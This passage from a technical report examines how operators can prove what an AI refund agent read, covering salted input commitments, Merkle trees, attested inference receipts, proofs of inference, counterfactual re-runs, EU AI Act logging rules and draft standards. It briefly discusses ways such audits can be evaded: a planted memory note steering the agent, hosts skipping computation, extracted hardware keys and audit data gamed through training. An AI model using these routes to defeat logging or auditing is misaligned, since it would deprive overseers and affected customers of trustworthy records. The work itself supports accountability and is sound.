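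Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the retailer used the reply that the fraud-score company sent, but their contract forbids both firms from disclosing scores. Each firm could give the regulator a digest of the reply. If the digests were unsalted, the regulator could guess the score from them. If each firm used its own salt, the digests would differ even for the same reply.

The two firms therefore need to share a salt that the regulator does not have:

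1. The retailer sends its query with a fresh 32-byte salt and a random reference for the refund.
2. The company writes the reply and computes the leaf digest L7 in the retailer's format.
3. The company signs L7 together with the reference, and sends the reply and signature back.
4. The retailer recomputes L7 from the reply and puts it in the tree.
5. The regulator receives L7, the siblings that lead to the root, and the company's signature.

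If everything matches, the regulator knows that the company signed the contents of leaf 7 for this refund, but learns nothing about the score. If the two firms present different values, the regulator cannot tell which of them changed the reply, or whether their software formatted it differently. The firms would then have to open the reply to a neutral auditor.

Farley's draft has a simpler field, `action_ref`, for matching records. Two systems that evaluate the same action each compute it by hashing the agent's identifier, the action type, the required permissions and the time. In one test, eight receipts from two systems had the same `action_ref`. But the hash doesn't cover the action's content, so a payment of 480 euros and one of 600 euros could also share an `action_ref`. An auditor can therefore use the field to find records that belong together, but not to confirm that they agree.

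### What reached the model

Even an authentic reply may never have reached the model. The retailer's software could hash a score of 82 into leaf 7 and put 32 into the prompt. The capture points described earlier matter because only the party that serves the model sees what the model receives.

The model's host is often a separate company. If it signed a digest of every request it received and every response it sent, an auditor could hash the finished prompt from leaf 9 and compare the result with the signed digest. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) dismisses such receipts because the client wants to detect cheating by the signer. That objection applies when customers suspect the host of running a cheaper model. The coffee machine's buyer suspects the retailer, and the host has little reason to lie on the retailer's behalf. For most disputes about an agent's inputs, the host's ordinary signature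 would probably be enough.

Mih's draft has three initial labels for who vouches for an action, but none yet covers a report that the host has signed and an auditor can check.

If the retailer runs the model itself, no outside host can sign. The usual alternative is a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor mentioned earlier. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, an individual Internet-Draft, defines a receipt for one model call inside such an environment:

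1. When the program starts, the hardware computes digests of the software it has loaded, called measurements.
2. The program generates a signing key inside the protected area. The hardware signs a document containing the measurements and a value that ties the key to them.
3. For each call, the program hashes the model's files, the request and the response, and signs the three hashes with its key.
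4. The auditor checks the hardware's document against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the measurements with those of the approved software, and confirms that the key in the document signed the receipt.

To rely on the receipt, the auditor has to trust that the hardware measures software correctly and protects its keys, and that the program hashes the same data it processes. The measurements identify the program but don't show what it hashes, so somebody has to read its source code and confirm that the code produces the measured software.

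The receipt's hashes fix a request and a response but do not prove that the model produced that response from that request, because the program may change the text between hashing it and giving it to the model. A valid receipt also does not establish when a particular call took place, because the hardware usually signs its document when the program starts. The receipt covers only the main processor, so an auditor has to check separately the protection of the graphics processors, where large models mostly run.

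The request hash has no salt and covers the whole request, so it has the same drawbacks as a single digest of the prompt. Tsyrulnikov lists, as an idea for a later version, hashing the system prompt, the user's input, retrieved text and tool results separately. A retailer could make better use of the hardware by running the code that builds the prompt inside it. The attested program would then compute the leaves, assemble the request from the same bytes and sign the root.

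TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, extends hardware-backed records to whole agents. OPAQUE developed the open specification with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that it would provide neutral governance (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A TRACE record links the runtime environment, the software, the policies applied, the data classifications and the tools an agent used. None of these items commits to the contents of the warehouse's note, so the retailer would still need its input root. Developers downloaded the reference library nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, which indicates interest but doesn't show how many agents produce TRACE records.

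Trusted hardware is weakest against the person who owns the machine. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these processors by measuring timing and shared memory, and by attaching equipment to machines in their possession. NVIDIA's paper on confidential computing for its H100 processor excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from its guarantee, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a page by the company noze. A retailer that keeps the hardware in its own building could attempt such an attack. Anyone who extracted the hardware's signing key could produce valid documents for software that never ran. The evidence is therefore stronger when a separate cloud company holds the machine.

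### Which model computed the answer

A proof of inference removes the need to trust hardware. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. With each answer, the operator also provides a proof that running those weights on the given prompt produces that answer. The auditor can check the proof without repeating the computation, and a zero-knowledge version also hides the weights.

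Proving time has fallen quickly, although most of the published times come from different machines. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports 599 seconds for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured larger GPT-2 models, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generated a proof for a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor and compared the result with those of other systems, including Anthropic's FlashProve.

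| Model size (parameters) | Tokens covered | Proving time | Hardware | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion (GPT-2 Large) | 16 | 526 s | 32 CPU threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| 7 billion | 1,024 | 34 s | one GPU | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | one GPU | Solberg |
| 32 billion | 4,096 | 93 s | one GPU | Solberg |
| 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 s | one GPU | Solberg |

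A token is a word or part of a word. The times are only a rough guide. The 7-billion row comes from a system called zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM at the same model size.

In June 2026, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still described such systems as early-stage infrastructure. By November, Solberg could prove a 4,096-token run for 6.4 US cents, a small addition to the cost of a 480 euro refund. Generating the proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so Solberg suits published models and auditors. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each of its proofs checks only one token of the answer, and the amount "480.00"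 may take several tokens.

A retailer cannot order such a proof after a dispute has begun. Ordinary models compute with floating-point numbers, and their results vary slightly with hardware and workload. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers, and the retailer would have to run that version from the start. In a test on Wikipedia text, the integer version's top-ranked next token matched the original model's at 86.3 percent of positions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the integer version scored 81.8 percent and the original scored 83.2 percent.

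Another approach is to check only parts of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the server commit to its intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and later open a few of them. Its guarantee is statistical. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers and reached 70 billion parameters, though in a single run. Song samples the computation of the model exactly as the host serves it, without an integer version. At the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the answer's tokens every time and still pass. This check would catch a host that secretly uses a cheaper model. But this kind of proof offers little protection for payment amounts, because someone could change a refund from 480 to 180 euros by altering a single digit.

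Even with a complete proof, an operator could run the same prompt twenty times and prove only the answer it liked, because models usually pick each token partly at random. Solberg's design derives the random seed from a value the client supplies. For the refund, the software could hash the customer's random value together with the input root, so the retailer could not pick the seed by itself.

Proving which model ran also doesn't show that the model is good. Luck and colleagues knew the audit data in advance and built a model's training data around it. An audit would certify the model as more than 99 percent accurate on the auditor's data, but it scored under 30 percent on new data of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked as designed. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. If an auditor tests the refund model on sample cases,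 the retailer should have to commit to the model before the auditor selects the cases.

### Whether the input mattered

Suppose the model received a note reading "opened" and deducted 20 percent. It may have used the note, or it may deduct 20 percent from every returned machine. The log would be the same either way, and the model's own account of its reasons may be wrong. An auditor can investigate by opening the commitments to all the inputs, running the model again with "opened" changed to "sealed", and seeing whether the deduction disappears.

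One re-run is not enough, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Random sampling is one cause. Rounding is another, since the result of adding floating-point numbers depends on their order:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) =  0.6
```

The order can change with the other requests the hardware is processing. A tiny difference may change one token, and every later token depends on it. Tsyrulnikov notes that production systems therefore do not reproduce their outputs bit for bit, so a different answer on a re-run is not evidence of tampering.

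The auditor should compare frequencies instead. In the earlier example of the planted memory note and the policy with deductions of 5 to 20 percent, suppose the agent deducts 20 percent in 92 of 100 runs with the note and in 18 of 100 without it. At most 18 of those 92 deductions would have happened without the note, so the note caused at least 74 of them, or about 80 percent, ignoring sampling error. This is good evidence of what probably happened on 3 November, but not proof.

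Removing one input at a time can miss an influence. If two memory notes contain the same instruction, deleting only one changes nothing, so the auditor has to delete both to see their effect. Testing every combination of eight inputs would take 256 versions of the prompt, or 25,600 runs at 100 runs per version, so the auditor has to test only the combinations that the dispute makes plausible.

An auditor can also use re-runs to expose an input that the retailer left out of the log. If a 480 euro payment never appears in 1,000 runs on the opened inputs, its probability under those inputs is likely below 0.3 percent. The auditor would then have reason to suspect that the model received other inputs or that a different model ran.

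All of this requires the exact prompt, the settings and the same version of the model. A retailer that runs a published model can store a copy of the weights with its log. A retailer that rents a model from a host depends on the host to keep the old version available, because the model can't be recovered from a digest of the version's name.

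## What do laws, assurance schemes and draft standards ask for now?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law on AI logs, but its logging rules cover only high-risk systems, so they would probably not apply to the refund agent. High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act covers systems used for sensitive purposes. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education and law enforcement among them. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and their safety components.

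Refunds for coffee machines are in neither group. If the retailer also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be judging creditworthiness, and the logging rules would apply to those decisions.

### Three articles on logs

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | the provider, which develops the system (or has it developed) and supplies or uses it under its own name | build the system so that it can record events automatically |
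| 19 | the provider | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | the deployer, which uses the system in its work | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

A retailer that built its own credit agent would be both provider and deployer. If it rented the agent from a platform, the platform would normally be the provider.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, notes that this lifetime is often longer than the customer's contract with the company that hosts the logs. A deployer must keep only the logs under its control, so a retailer that leaves its platform may lose the logs without breaking the rule. It should secure a right to export them when it signs the contract.

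According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers have to keep logs for at least six months and choose a period that suits the system's purpose, though other laws, especially on data protection, may change it. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months may be too short for an ordinary retailer, because EU sellers are liable for defects in consumer goods for at least two years and a dispute can begin long after the minimum period ends.

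### Whether the law covers inputs

Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or any other protection against later changes to a log. It also has no general list of what to record. Instead, a log has to include events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release;
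- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Replacing the model behind a credit agent might qualify. The first purpose therefore gives a fairly direct reason to record configuration, such as the model version, the system prompt and the tool definitions. Mih's records of configuration changes would suit that purpose well.

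The case for recording content, such as a customer's message or an order record, depends more on interpretation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* says that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, but connects the first purpose with finding the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour. On that reading, if a false database entry led the credit agent to wrongly reject a customer, an investigator should be able to find the entry through the log.

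The Act requires input data explicitly for one category, remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces in a crowd with a police database. Its log has to provide at least:

1. the start and end of each use;
2. the reference database that the system searched;
3. the input data for which the search found a match;
4. the people who verified the result.

The third item covers only matches, so the minimum does not include faces that the system failed to recognise. It also covers the data itself, so a commitment such as a digest could protect a stored photograph against replacement but could not be stored instead of it.

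For other systems, the retention rule applies to the logs, which may contain only salted digests. If the retailer kept such a log for six months but deleted the inputs and salts after a week, an authority could reasonably object that the log no longer provides the traceability that Article 12 is meant to ensure. The wording of Article 26(6) does not settle whether keeping the log alone is enough, and no court has had to decide because the rule does not apply yet.

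Deployers must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control it. The rule doesn't require them to record individual inputs, although a deployer with input commitments could later show which data it had used.

Even a complete record of inputs might not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of Article 12 when people and AI systems share high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective oversight. If a person approved the credit agent's decision, for example, the eight leaves would show what the model read but not whether that person had examined any of it.

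### The new dates

The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lawmakers adopted it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

| High-risk systems | Logging rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive purposes in Annex III, such as judging creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
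| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, according to the regulation's second recital, but Legal 500 stresses that the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late, so companies should not plan on another extension.

A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An instalment agent launched in 2026 could run without the required logs after December 2027 as long as its design did not change significantly. That exemption may not last long, since operators often change an agent's model and tools. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

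The Omnibus also added Article 26 to the guidelines that the European Commission has to write, which already had to cover Article 12. The Commission could use them to explain whether a log must identify the inputs to a decision, and whether the retention period extends to the data needed to open a commitment.

One obligation already affects the refund agent. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact with people have had to ensure those people know they are dealing with AI. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that these providers include organisations with a chatbot under their own brand. The retailer must tell the customer that an AI system is handling the refund, but the rule does not require it to record what the system read.

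### Standards for AI logging

Technical standards are likely to determine how companies comply with Article 12 in practice. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, as Data Protection Report explains. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method is adequate.

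The two most relevant projects are ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The scope of ISO/IEC 24970 covers common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, which describes the data a log contains and how the parts relate.

*EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), a developer's post whose title gives the old date, reported that ISO had not completed a logging standard by May 2026. The Omnibus confirmed in July that the European standards were also late. An international standard would not bring the legal presumption by itself, because the EU first has to adopt it, or a European version of it, as a harmonised standard.

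Operators therefore have no settled text specifying how to commit to an agent's inputs under Article 12. If the final information model required an input digest, many companies would probably add one to gain the presumption of conformity. A standard that required only a timestamp and an event type would not solve the retailer's original problem.

### Established assurance schemes

Businesses often have to satisfy customers, insurers or card companies as well as regulators. Three established schemes with different aims influence their logs.

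SOC 2 is a report in which an accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. Every SOC 2 report covers security, which includes monitoring for unusual activity. The company can add other categories, such as processing integrity, which requires procedures to store inputs, items in processing and outputs completely and accurately. This requirement overlaps with the purpose of an input commitment, but it doesn't require a hash, and the accountant could be satisfied with a database that has good access controls and backups.

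ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its control A.6.2.8 covers event logs, which the organisation should keep at least while the system is in use. Under the accompanying guidance, a log can include the data on which the system operates. The organisation decides the details and can omit a control if it justifies doing so. The logging control does not prescribe a data format or a cryptographic method.

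PCI DSS is the card industry's security standard for businesses that handle payment cards. Version 4.0.1 has the most exact logging rules of the three. Log entries must include details such as the user, the time, the type of event and the result. Businesses must protect logs from unauthorised changes, use software that raises an alert when somebody alters existing entries, and keep the logs for at least 12 months. These rules cover access to card data and the systems around it, so they would help an investigator find out who opened the retailer's card database, but not why the agent deducted 120 euros.

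| | Records of inputs | Protection against changes | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | explicit only for remote biometric identification | no method specified | six months |
| SOC 2 | if the report covers processing integrity | general controls, no set method | none fixed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | possible content of a log | not in the logging control | none fixed |
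| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | no | yes, with change detection | 12 months |

An auditor can therefore approve a company under any of these schemes even though nobody outside it could check what its agent read.

### Claims of compliance

Log format specifications often list the laws and schemes that the format supports. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) has the most extensive list among the drafts discussed here, covering the AI Act, the three schemes above and both logging standards. The mapping is Sharif's own, and several entries are wrong or out of date, although the current revision appeared on 19 August 2026, more than three weeks after the Omnibus entered into force.

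| Sharif's account | The published position |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's logging rules apply from August 2026 | They apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 12(1) sets the six-month minimum | Articles 19 and 26(6) set it |
| Article 12(2) requires logging to follow recognised standards | The final text has no such rule, though the Commission's 2021 proposal did |
| ISO/IEC 24970 covers the life cycle of AI systems | It covers logging, and ISO/IEC 5338 covers the life cycle |
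| Requirement 10.7 of PCI DSS 4.0.1 concerns retention | Requirement 10.5 does, and 10.7 had that role in an older version |

These mistakes don't affect the hash chain in Sharif's format, but an operator should not use the mapping as a compliance checklist. The draft also prohibits raw inputs in audit records. A face-recognition operator that followed this rule could lack the input data that Article 12 requires, unless it kept the images in a separate store. Sharif permits such a store for debugging and requires it to link to the audit record.

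Sharif recommends (as a SHOULD) keeping the logs of high-risk systems for 12 months and other logs for six. Both periods start when the agent's session closes. The longer period exceeds the legal minimum and allows time for audits and investigations.

### How the drafts treat input digests

No scheme above specifies a digest of an agent's inputs, so an operator has to look in the Internet-Drafts for one. The table gives the level each draft assigns to the most relevant digests. Quoted words come from the drafts.

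| Draft | What the digest covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif, revision 01 | the input to the agent, `input_hash` | "OPTIONAL" in the list of fields, but "MUST use" in the privacy section |
| Sharif, revision 01 | a tool call's parameters and the tool's response | "REQUIRED" |
| Mih, revision 06 | everything the agent read, `agent_input_digest` | none stated |
| Mih, revision 06 | the request that carries out an action | "MAY be present" when planned, "SHOULD be present" when sent |
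| Mih, revision 06 | the response to that request | "MUST be present" when confirmed |
| Farley, revision 03 | a tool's input or output, `payload_digest` | "OPTIONAL" |
| Farley, revision 03 | the policy in force, `policy_digest` | "OPTIONAL" |
| Farley, revision 03 | fields for selective disclosure | "OPTIONAL" |
| Emirdag | the agent's whole raw input | required |
| Kamimura, revision 04 | the prompt of each logged attempt | required |
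| Sahu | sensitive content that the record leaves out | recommended |

Sharif's two rules for `input_hash` conflict. The field list says that a record MAY contain it. The privacy section bans raw inputs and outputs and says that implementations MUST use `input_hash` and `output_hash` instead. The most sensible reading is that an operator may omit the input, but must use a hash if it records the input. A strict reader could also conclude that every record needs both hashes, so two conformance tests could give different results for the same log. The next revision should state which reading is right.

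The rules for tool calls are clearer, and they matter more for the refund. If the agent fetched the order record through a tool, the log must contain a hash of the response, which includes the warehouse's note. The levels for all eight inputs would be:

| Input to the refund | Nearest field in Sharif's format | Level |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | configuration hash in the session's first record | SHOULD |
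| Tool definitions | list of enabled tools in the same record | SHOULD, but the example contains only names |
| Model and settings | model identifier; operating parameters | OPTIONAL; SHOULD |
| Customer's message | `input_hash` | OPTIONAL |
| Order record, fetched with a tool | hash of the tool's response | REQUIRED |
| Refund policy, pasted into the prompt | policy identifier or `input_hash` | OPTIONAL |
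| Fraud score, fetched with a tool | hash of the tool's response | REQUIRED |
| Memory note, added by the software | `input_hash` | OPTIONAL |

Whether the hash is REQUIRED depends on how the programmers connected the data. If the retailer's software looked up the order itself and pasted the record into the prompt, there would be no tool call and the hash would not be REQUIRED, even though the model would read the same words. A rule based on what reaches the model would treat both cases the same.

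Sharif does not specify a salt for these hashes, so someone could still work out the contents of a short record by guessing. The same weakness affects an optional fingerprint of an action's full content, which should stay in the log after the operator erases the content. Sharif claims that nobody can reverse this fingerprint, but that is true only for long, unpredictable content.

For high-risk systems, Sharif also requires the software to record the decision to allow a payment before the agent moves money, and to record the result afterwards. The two records must share the same details or refer to each other. If the payment is a tool call, the first record contains a hash of the payment's parameters, including the amount. It need not contain `input_hash`, so it may commit to the intended payment but not to what the agent had read.

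Mih's levels have a similar gap for a completed payment, because once an action is confirmed, they require no digest except the response digest. A Capsule for the 480 euro refund could therefore meet these rules without a digest of the order record, the policy or anything else the model consulted.

Farley requires even less about data. A receipt for an access decision must include the tool's name, the verdict, and the receipt's own type, issuer and time. It can omit every digest in the table and still be valid. The detailed rules for policy digests and Merkle roots apply only if the issuer includes them.

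### Why the levels differ

The strictest rule in each draft usually covers the evidence needed for the claim that the record is meant to support. Mih wants a Capsule to show what the agent actually did, including whether a payment was completed or only attempted. Distinguishing the two requires a digest of the response but not one of the order record. Farley's receipts record a gate's decision about a tool, so the tool and the decision are mandatory.

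The same reasoning leads to a different result in Kamimura's draft. Its records concern how a system handled a request, and the prompt identifies that request, so the draft requires the prompt's hash. Sirkkavaara's receipts, described earlier, contain digests of the permission and the arguments that a gate examined, because those determine the gate's verdict. None of these designs starts from the customer's question of what the agent knew about the box.

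Ease of adoption is another reason. Sharif states as a design goal that "Mandatory fields are minimal", so operators can start with simple records and add more later. Fields that require changes throughout a company's software would make the format harder to adopt. Hashing a payment provider's response takes one step at one point in the program, while a digest of the full consulted state requires the operator to capture the prompt, tools, memory and retrieved documents.

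Broad formats also have to fit very different events. Farley's draft includes receipts for access decisions, contests between two AI agents, and formal debates. Requiring every receipt to have a field for the inputs to a payment would make little sense. A broad format could still require the field for one type of record, as Sharif does for tool calls.

Even a MUST in these documents is only a condition for conforming to the draft, and conforming is voluntary. It would bind the retailer only if a law, a customer's contract or a certification scheme required the format. Until then, the retailer could omit `input_root` without breaking any rule in the drafts.

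### Who writes the drafts

People from organisations with a stake in the subject wrote much of this material. Sharif works at CyberSecAI Ltd, Farley at ScopeBlind and Mih at Action State Group. Kamimura's organisation promotes its own record-keeping standard.

In some drafts, the connection with a company's software is visible in the text. Farley defines a receipt type called `scopeblind:spending_authority` and recommends identifiers for signing keys that start with `sb:`. Mih, whose company wrote all the listed Capsule implementations, leaves renewing old receipts over decades to "a service" outside the draft. A company could sell that service.

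These commercial interests are a reason for caution about claims that a format satisfies a law or that a particular field is essential. They could influence the levels in either direction, because a low minimum attracts users while a strict requirement can create demand for a product. They do not make the cryptography wrong, since anyone can recompute a hash regardless of who designed the format. The people who build such systems also know their practical problems well.

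Henk Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, co-wrote two other proposals. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) define a format for records of an agent's conversations in both JSON and CBOR. Their stated concern is whether a record truthfully represents what the agent did. The second proposal is the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz mentioned earlier, which connects a user's intent with delegation, authorisation and execution. It makes hardware or software attestation optional. Its first version was due to expire on 19 November 2026.

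No IETF working group had adopted the drafts by Mih, Farley or Sharif in the versions discussed here. An adopted draft's file name normally starts with `draft-ietf`, while an individual draft has its author's name in place of `ietf`, as in `draft-mih-scitt-agent-action-capsule`. Mih and Sharif aim for the standards track. Farley seeks only informational status, so publication as an RFC would not make that format an internet standard.

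The underlying tools are further along in standardization, since SCITT and SD-JWT are already RFCs. A retailer can build an input commitment from these and SHA-256 today, but it has to decide for itself which inputs to include, how to arrange them and how long to keep the openings.

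## Should a standard require input commitments or only recommend them?

A standard could make those choices for every operator, for some, or for none. The table lists four options that cover most of this range, each written as a one-sentence clause with example figures.

| Option | Specimen clause |
|---|---|
| Require for every action | "Before an agent acts, the operator MUST record a salted commitment to every input the model received, and MUST keep the openings for 12 months." |
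| Recommend | "Before an agent acts, the operator SHOULD record a salted commitment to every input the model received, and SHOULD keep the openings for 12 months." |
| Require above a threshold | "Before an agent takes an action that puts more than 100 euros at stake, decides a person's access to a service, or cannot be reversed within a day, the operator MUST record a salted commitment to every input the model received, and MUST keep the openings for 12 months." |
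| Require the result | "For any action in the past 12 months, the operator MUST be able to show an auditor, within 10 working days, every input the model received, with evidence outside the operator's sole control that nobody has changed them since." |

The result clause sets a test but does not specify a method. A retailer could pass the test by using input commitments, by sending full copies of the inputs to an independent archive as the agent works, or by obtaining signed copies from the model's host.

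A recommendation is the weakest option, because an operator can decline to follow it without explaining why and still conform. A standard could at least require the operator to document its reasons. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from the open-source financial industry foundation FINOS, has such a rule. It sorts uses of agents into four tiers, from no retained data to a full audit trail with cryptographic protection. Even in the lowest tier, an operator should document the risk analysis behind its choice.

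### The case for a requirement

The best argument for a requirement is that commitments cannot be made after the fact. When the customer complains on 10 November, the retailer can still get the payment provider's statement for 3 November, because the provider keeps it anyway, but it will have a commitment from that day only if its software made one then. The retailer also has too little reason to make commitments in advance, since the customer bears much of the loss when evidence is missing. But a full copy in an independent archive would preserve the inputs just as well, so this argument supports the result clause as much as a requirement to use commitments.

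Dishonest operators are another reason to require commitments. An operator that expects its log to be embarrassing will skip an optional field, and nobody can tell it apart from the honest operators that skipped the field to save work. If the standard requires the field, a missing commitment is itself a failure. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats a lost log the same way, as a record-keeping fault that the auditor reports separately from whether the agent broke a rule.

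A requirement cannot stop an operator from leaving an input out, since no hash or signature reveals what the software never recorded. But it forces the operator to choose what to leave out before anyone has complained. On 3 November, nobody at the retailer knew that the word "opened" would matter. A requirement therefore protects well against operators that alter their records after a complaint, but poorly against those that planned to cheat from the start.

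Auditors also need comparable records, so that a firm auditing 200 retailers can use one verifier for all of them. However, the Capsule draft does not say which inputs `agent_input_digest` covers, so requiring the field would give the auditor 200 fields with the same name and different contents. Comparability is a persuasive reason to require commitments only if the standard also fixes the list of inputs and their form.

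### What commitments cost

The developers of *Agent Flight Recorder* measured its cost by adding one layer at a time. They recorded 10,000 synthetic events with each version on an Apple computer:

| Version | Median time per event | Size per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured event in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| With a Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
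| With a signed blockchain transaction for every tree | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to the plain log. The paper's headline figures of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes are totals, although it presents them as additions. About one event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because the software builds a tree and signs a transaction. It could do this work in the background. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

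Publishing the roots would cost a projected 2.30 US dollars per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with 6,885 dollars on Ethereum itself. At the lower rate, an operator logging a million events a day would pay 23 dollars a day. An operator whose auditor already trusts a time-stamping authority or a transparency service doesn't need a blockchain.

Zhang's system is slower because it saves each action to disk before returning a receipt. Only a small program, which Zhang calls a kernel, writes to the log. It checks that the agent may take the action, appends an entry to a Merkle tree and returns the entry's position and hash. On a desktop computer, these steps took 0.7 milliseconds for actions that read data and about 1.3 milliseconds for others, and the kernel handled around 400 actions a second.

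A million actions a day is about 12 a second, well within that rate. But the current version loads every earlier hash whenever it adds an entry, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical. At a million actions a day, a log reaches that size in about two and a half hours. Zhang describes fixing this by loading only the hashes that a proof needs.

The events in these tests are small, so the figures leave out the work of hashing a long prompt. Suppose an operator's agents take a million actions a day, and the model reads 40 kilobytes before each one. A processor core hashes roughly one gigabyte a second:

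```
data to hash:       1,000,000 × 40 KB     = 40 GB a day
time to hash it:    40 GB ÷ 1 GB/s        = 40 seconds a day
roots to keep:      1,000,000 × 32 bytes  = 32 MB a day
openings to keep:   1,000,000 × 40 KB     = 40 GB a day
```

Hashing takes 40 microseconds per action, while a call to a language model usually takes a second or more. The main burden is retaining the openings, which take up 1,250 times as much space as the roots. They reach 14.6 terabytes over 12 months, plus a little for the salts. If 30 of the 40 kilobytes per action are a system prompt, tool definitions and a policy that rarely change, the operator can keep one copy of each version, which reduces the total to under 4 terabytes.

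Storing even the full 14.6 terabytes would cost only about 290 dollars a month, or 10 dollars a day, at an assumed 2 US cents per gigabyte per month. By comparison, the model processes about 10 billion tokens a day, which would cost 1,000 dollars even at a low price of 10 cents per million tokens. Looking after the data costs more than storing it, because the operator has to protect a year of customers' messages from theft, delete one person's data when the law requires it, and find the right inputs when an auditor asks for them.

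If a rule required digests but not openings, an operator could avoid nearly all of this by logging a 32-byte digest and discarding the inputs. Zhang's kernel already accepts such entries. It requires an input digest before it records that an agent ran a command, but it checks only the digest's format, so 64 random hexadecimal characters would pass. *Agent Flight Recorder* has a related limit. If the only store of event contents were lost, the remaining commitment would prove that a log existed but not what it contained. All four specimen clauses therefore cover the inputs themselves as well as the evidence about them.

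### Five objections

Critics could say that mandatory commitments give false assurance. The root of the refund tree would still verify if the warehouse's note were wrong or the software had left out a ninth text. If every compliant operator could advertise "cryptographically verified decisions", buyers might take this as a promise that the decisions are good.

A standard could require commitments and also limit misleading advertising by making operators state exactly what a commitment covers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* advises buyers who hear of "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write. These measures help auditors and professional buyers, but not a customer who sees only a badge on a website. However, the same badge could appear if the standard only recommended commitments, so the risk of misleading advertising is a reason to control how operators describe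 commitments and hardly a reason to make them optional.

A more serious problem is that the formats are still changing. The Capsule draft changed enough during 2026 that current verifiers reject some older records. Supporters of a requirement can answer that the underlying parts are stable, since SHA-256, salts and Merkle trees have been used for many years, and that an operator can publish its own construction for auditors to follow. This refutes the argument for having no rule, but it does not justify a clause that names one of today's drafts.

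The closest official texts do not yet cover commitments to inputs. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, ISO's standard on AI logging had reached its final-draft stage by September 2026, and an IETF working group had adopted a draft on agents' identities that requires tamper-evident audit records. The seven fields required by the IETF draft include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of a payment.

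Privacy advocates may object that a commitment leaves a permanent trace of personal data in a log that nobody can edit. If the commitment is salted, deleting the input and the salt mostly answers this objection. Deletion doesn't answer it for unsalted digests of guessable inputs, which is why the specimen clauses specify salted commitments.

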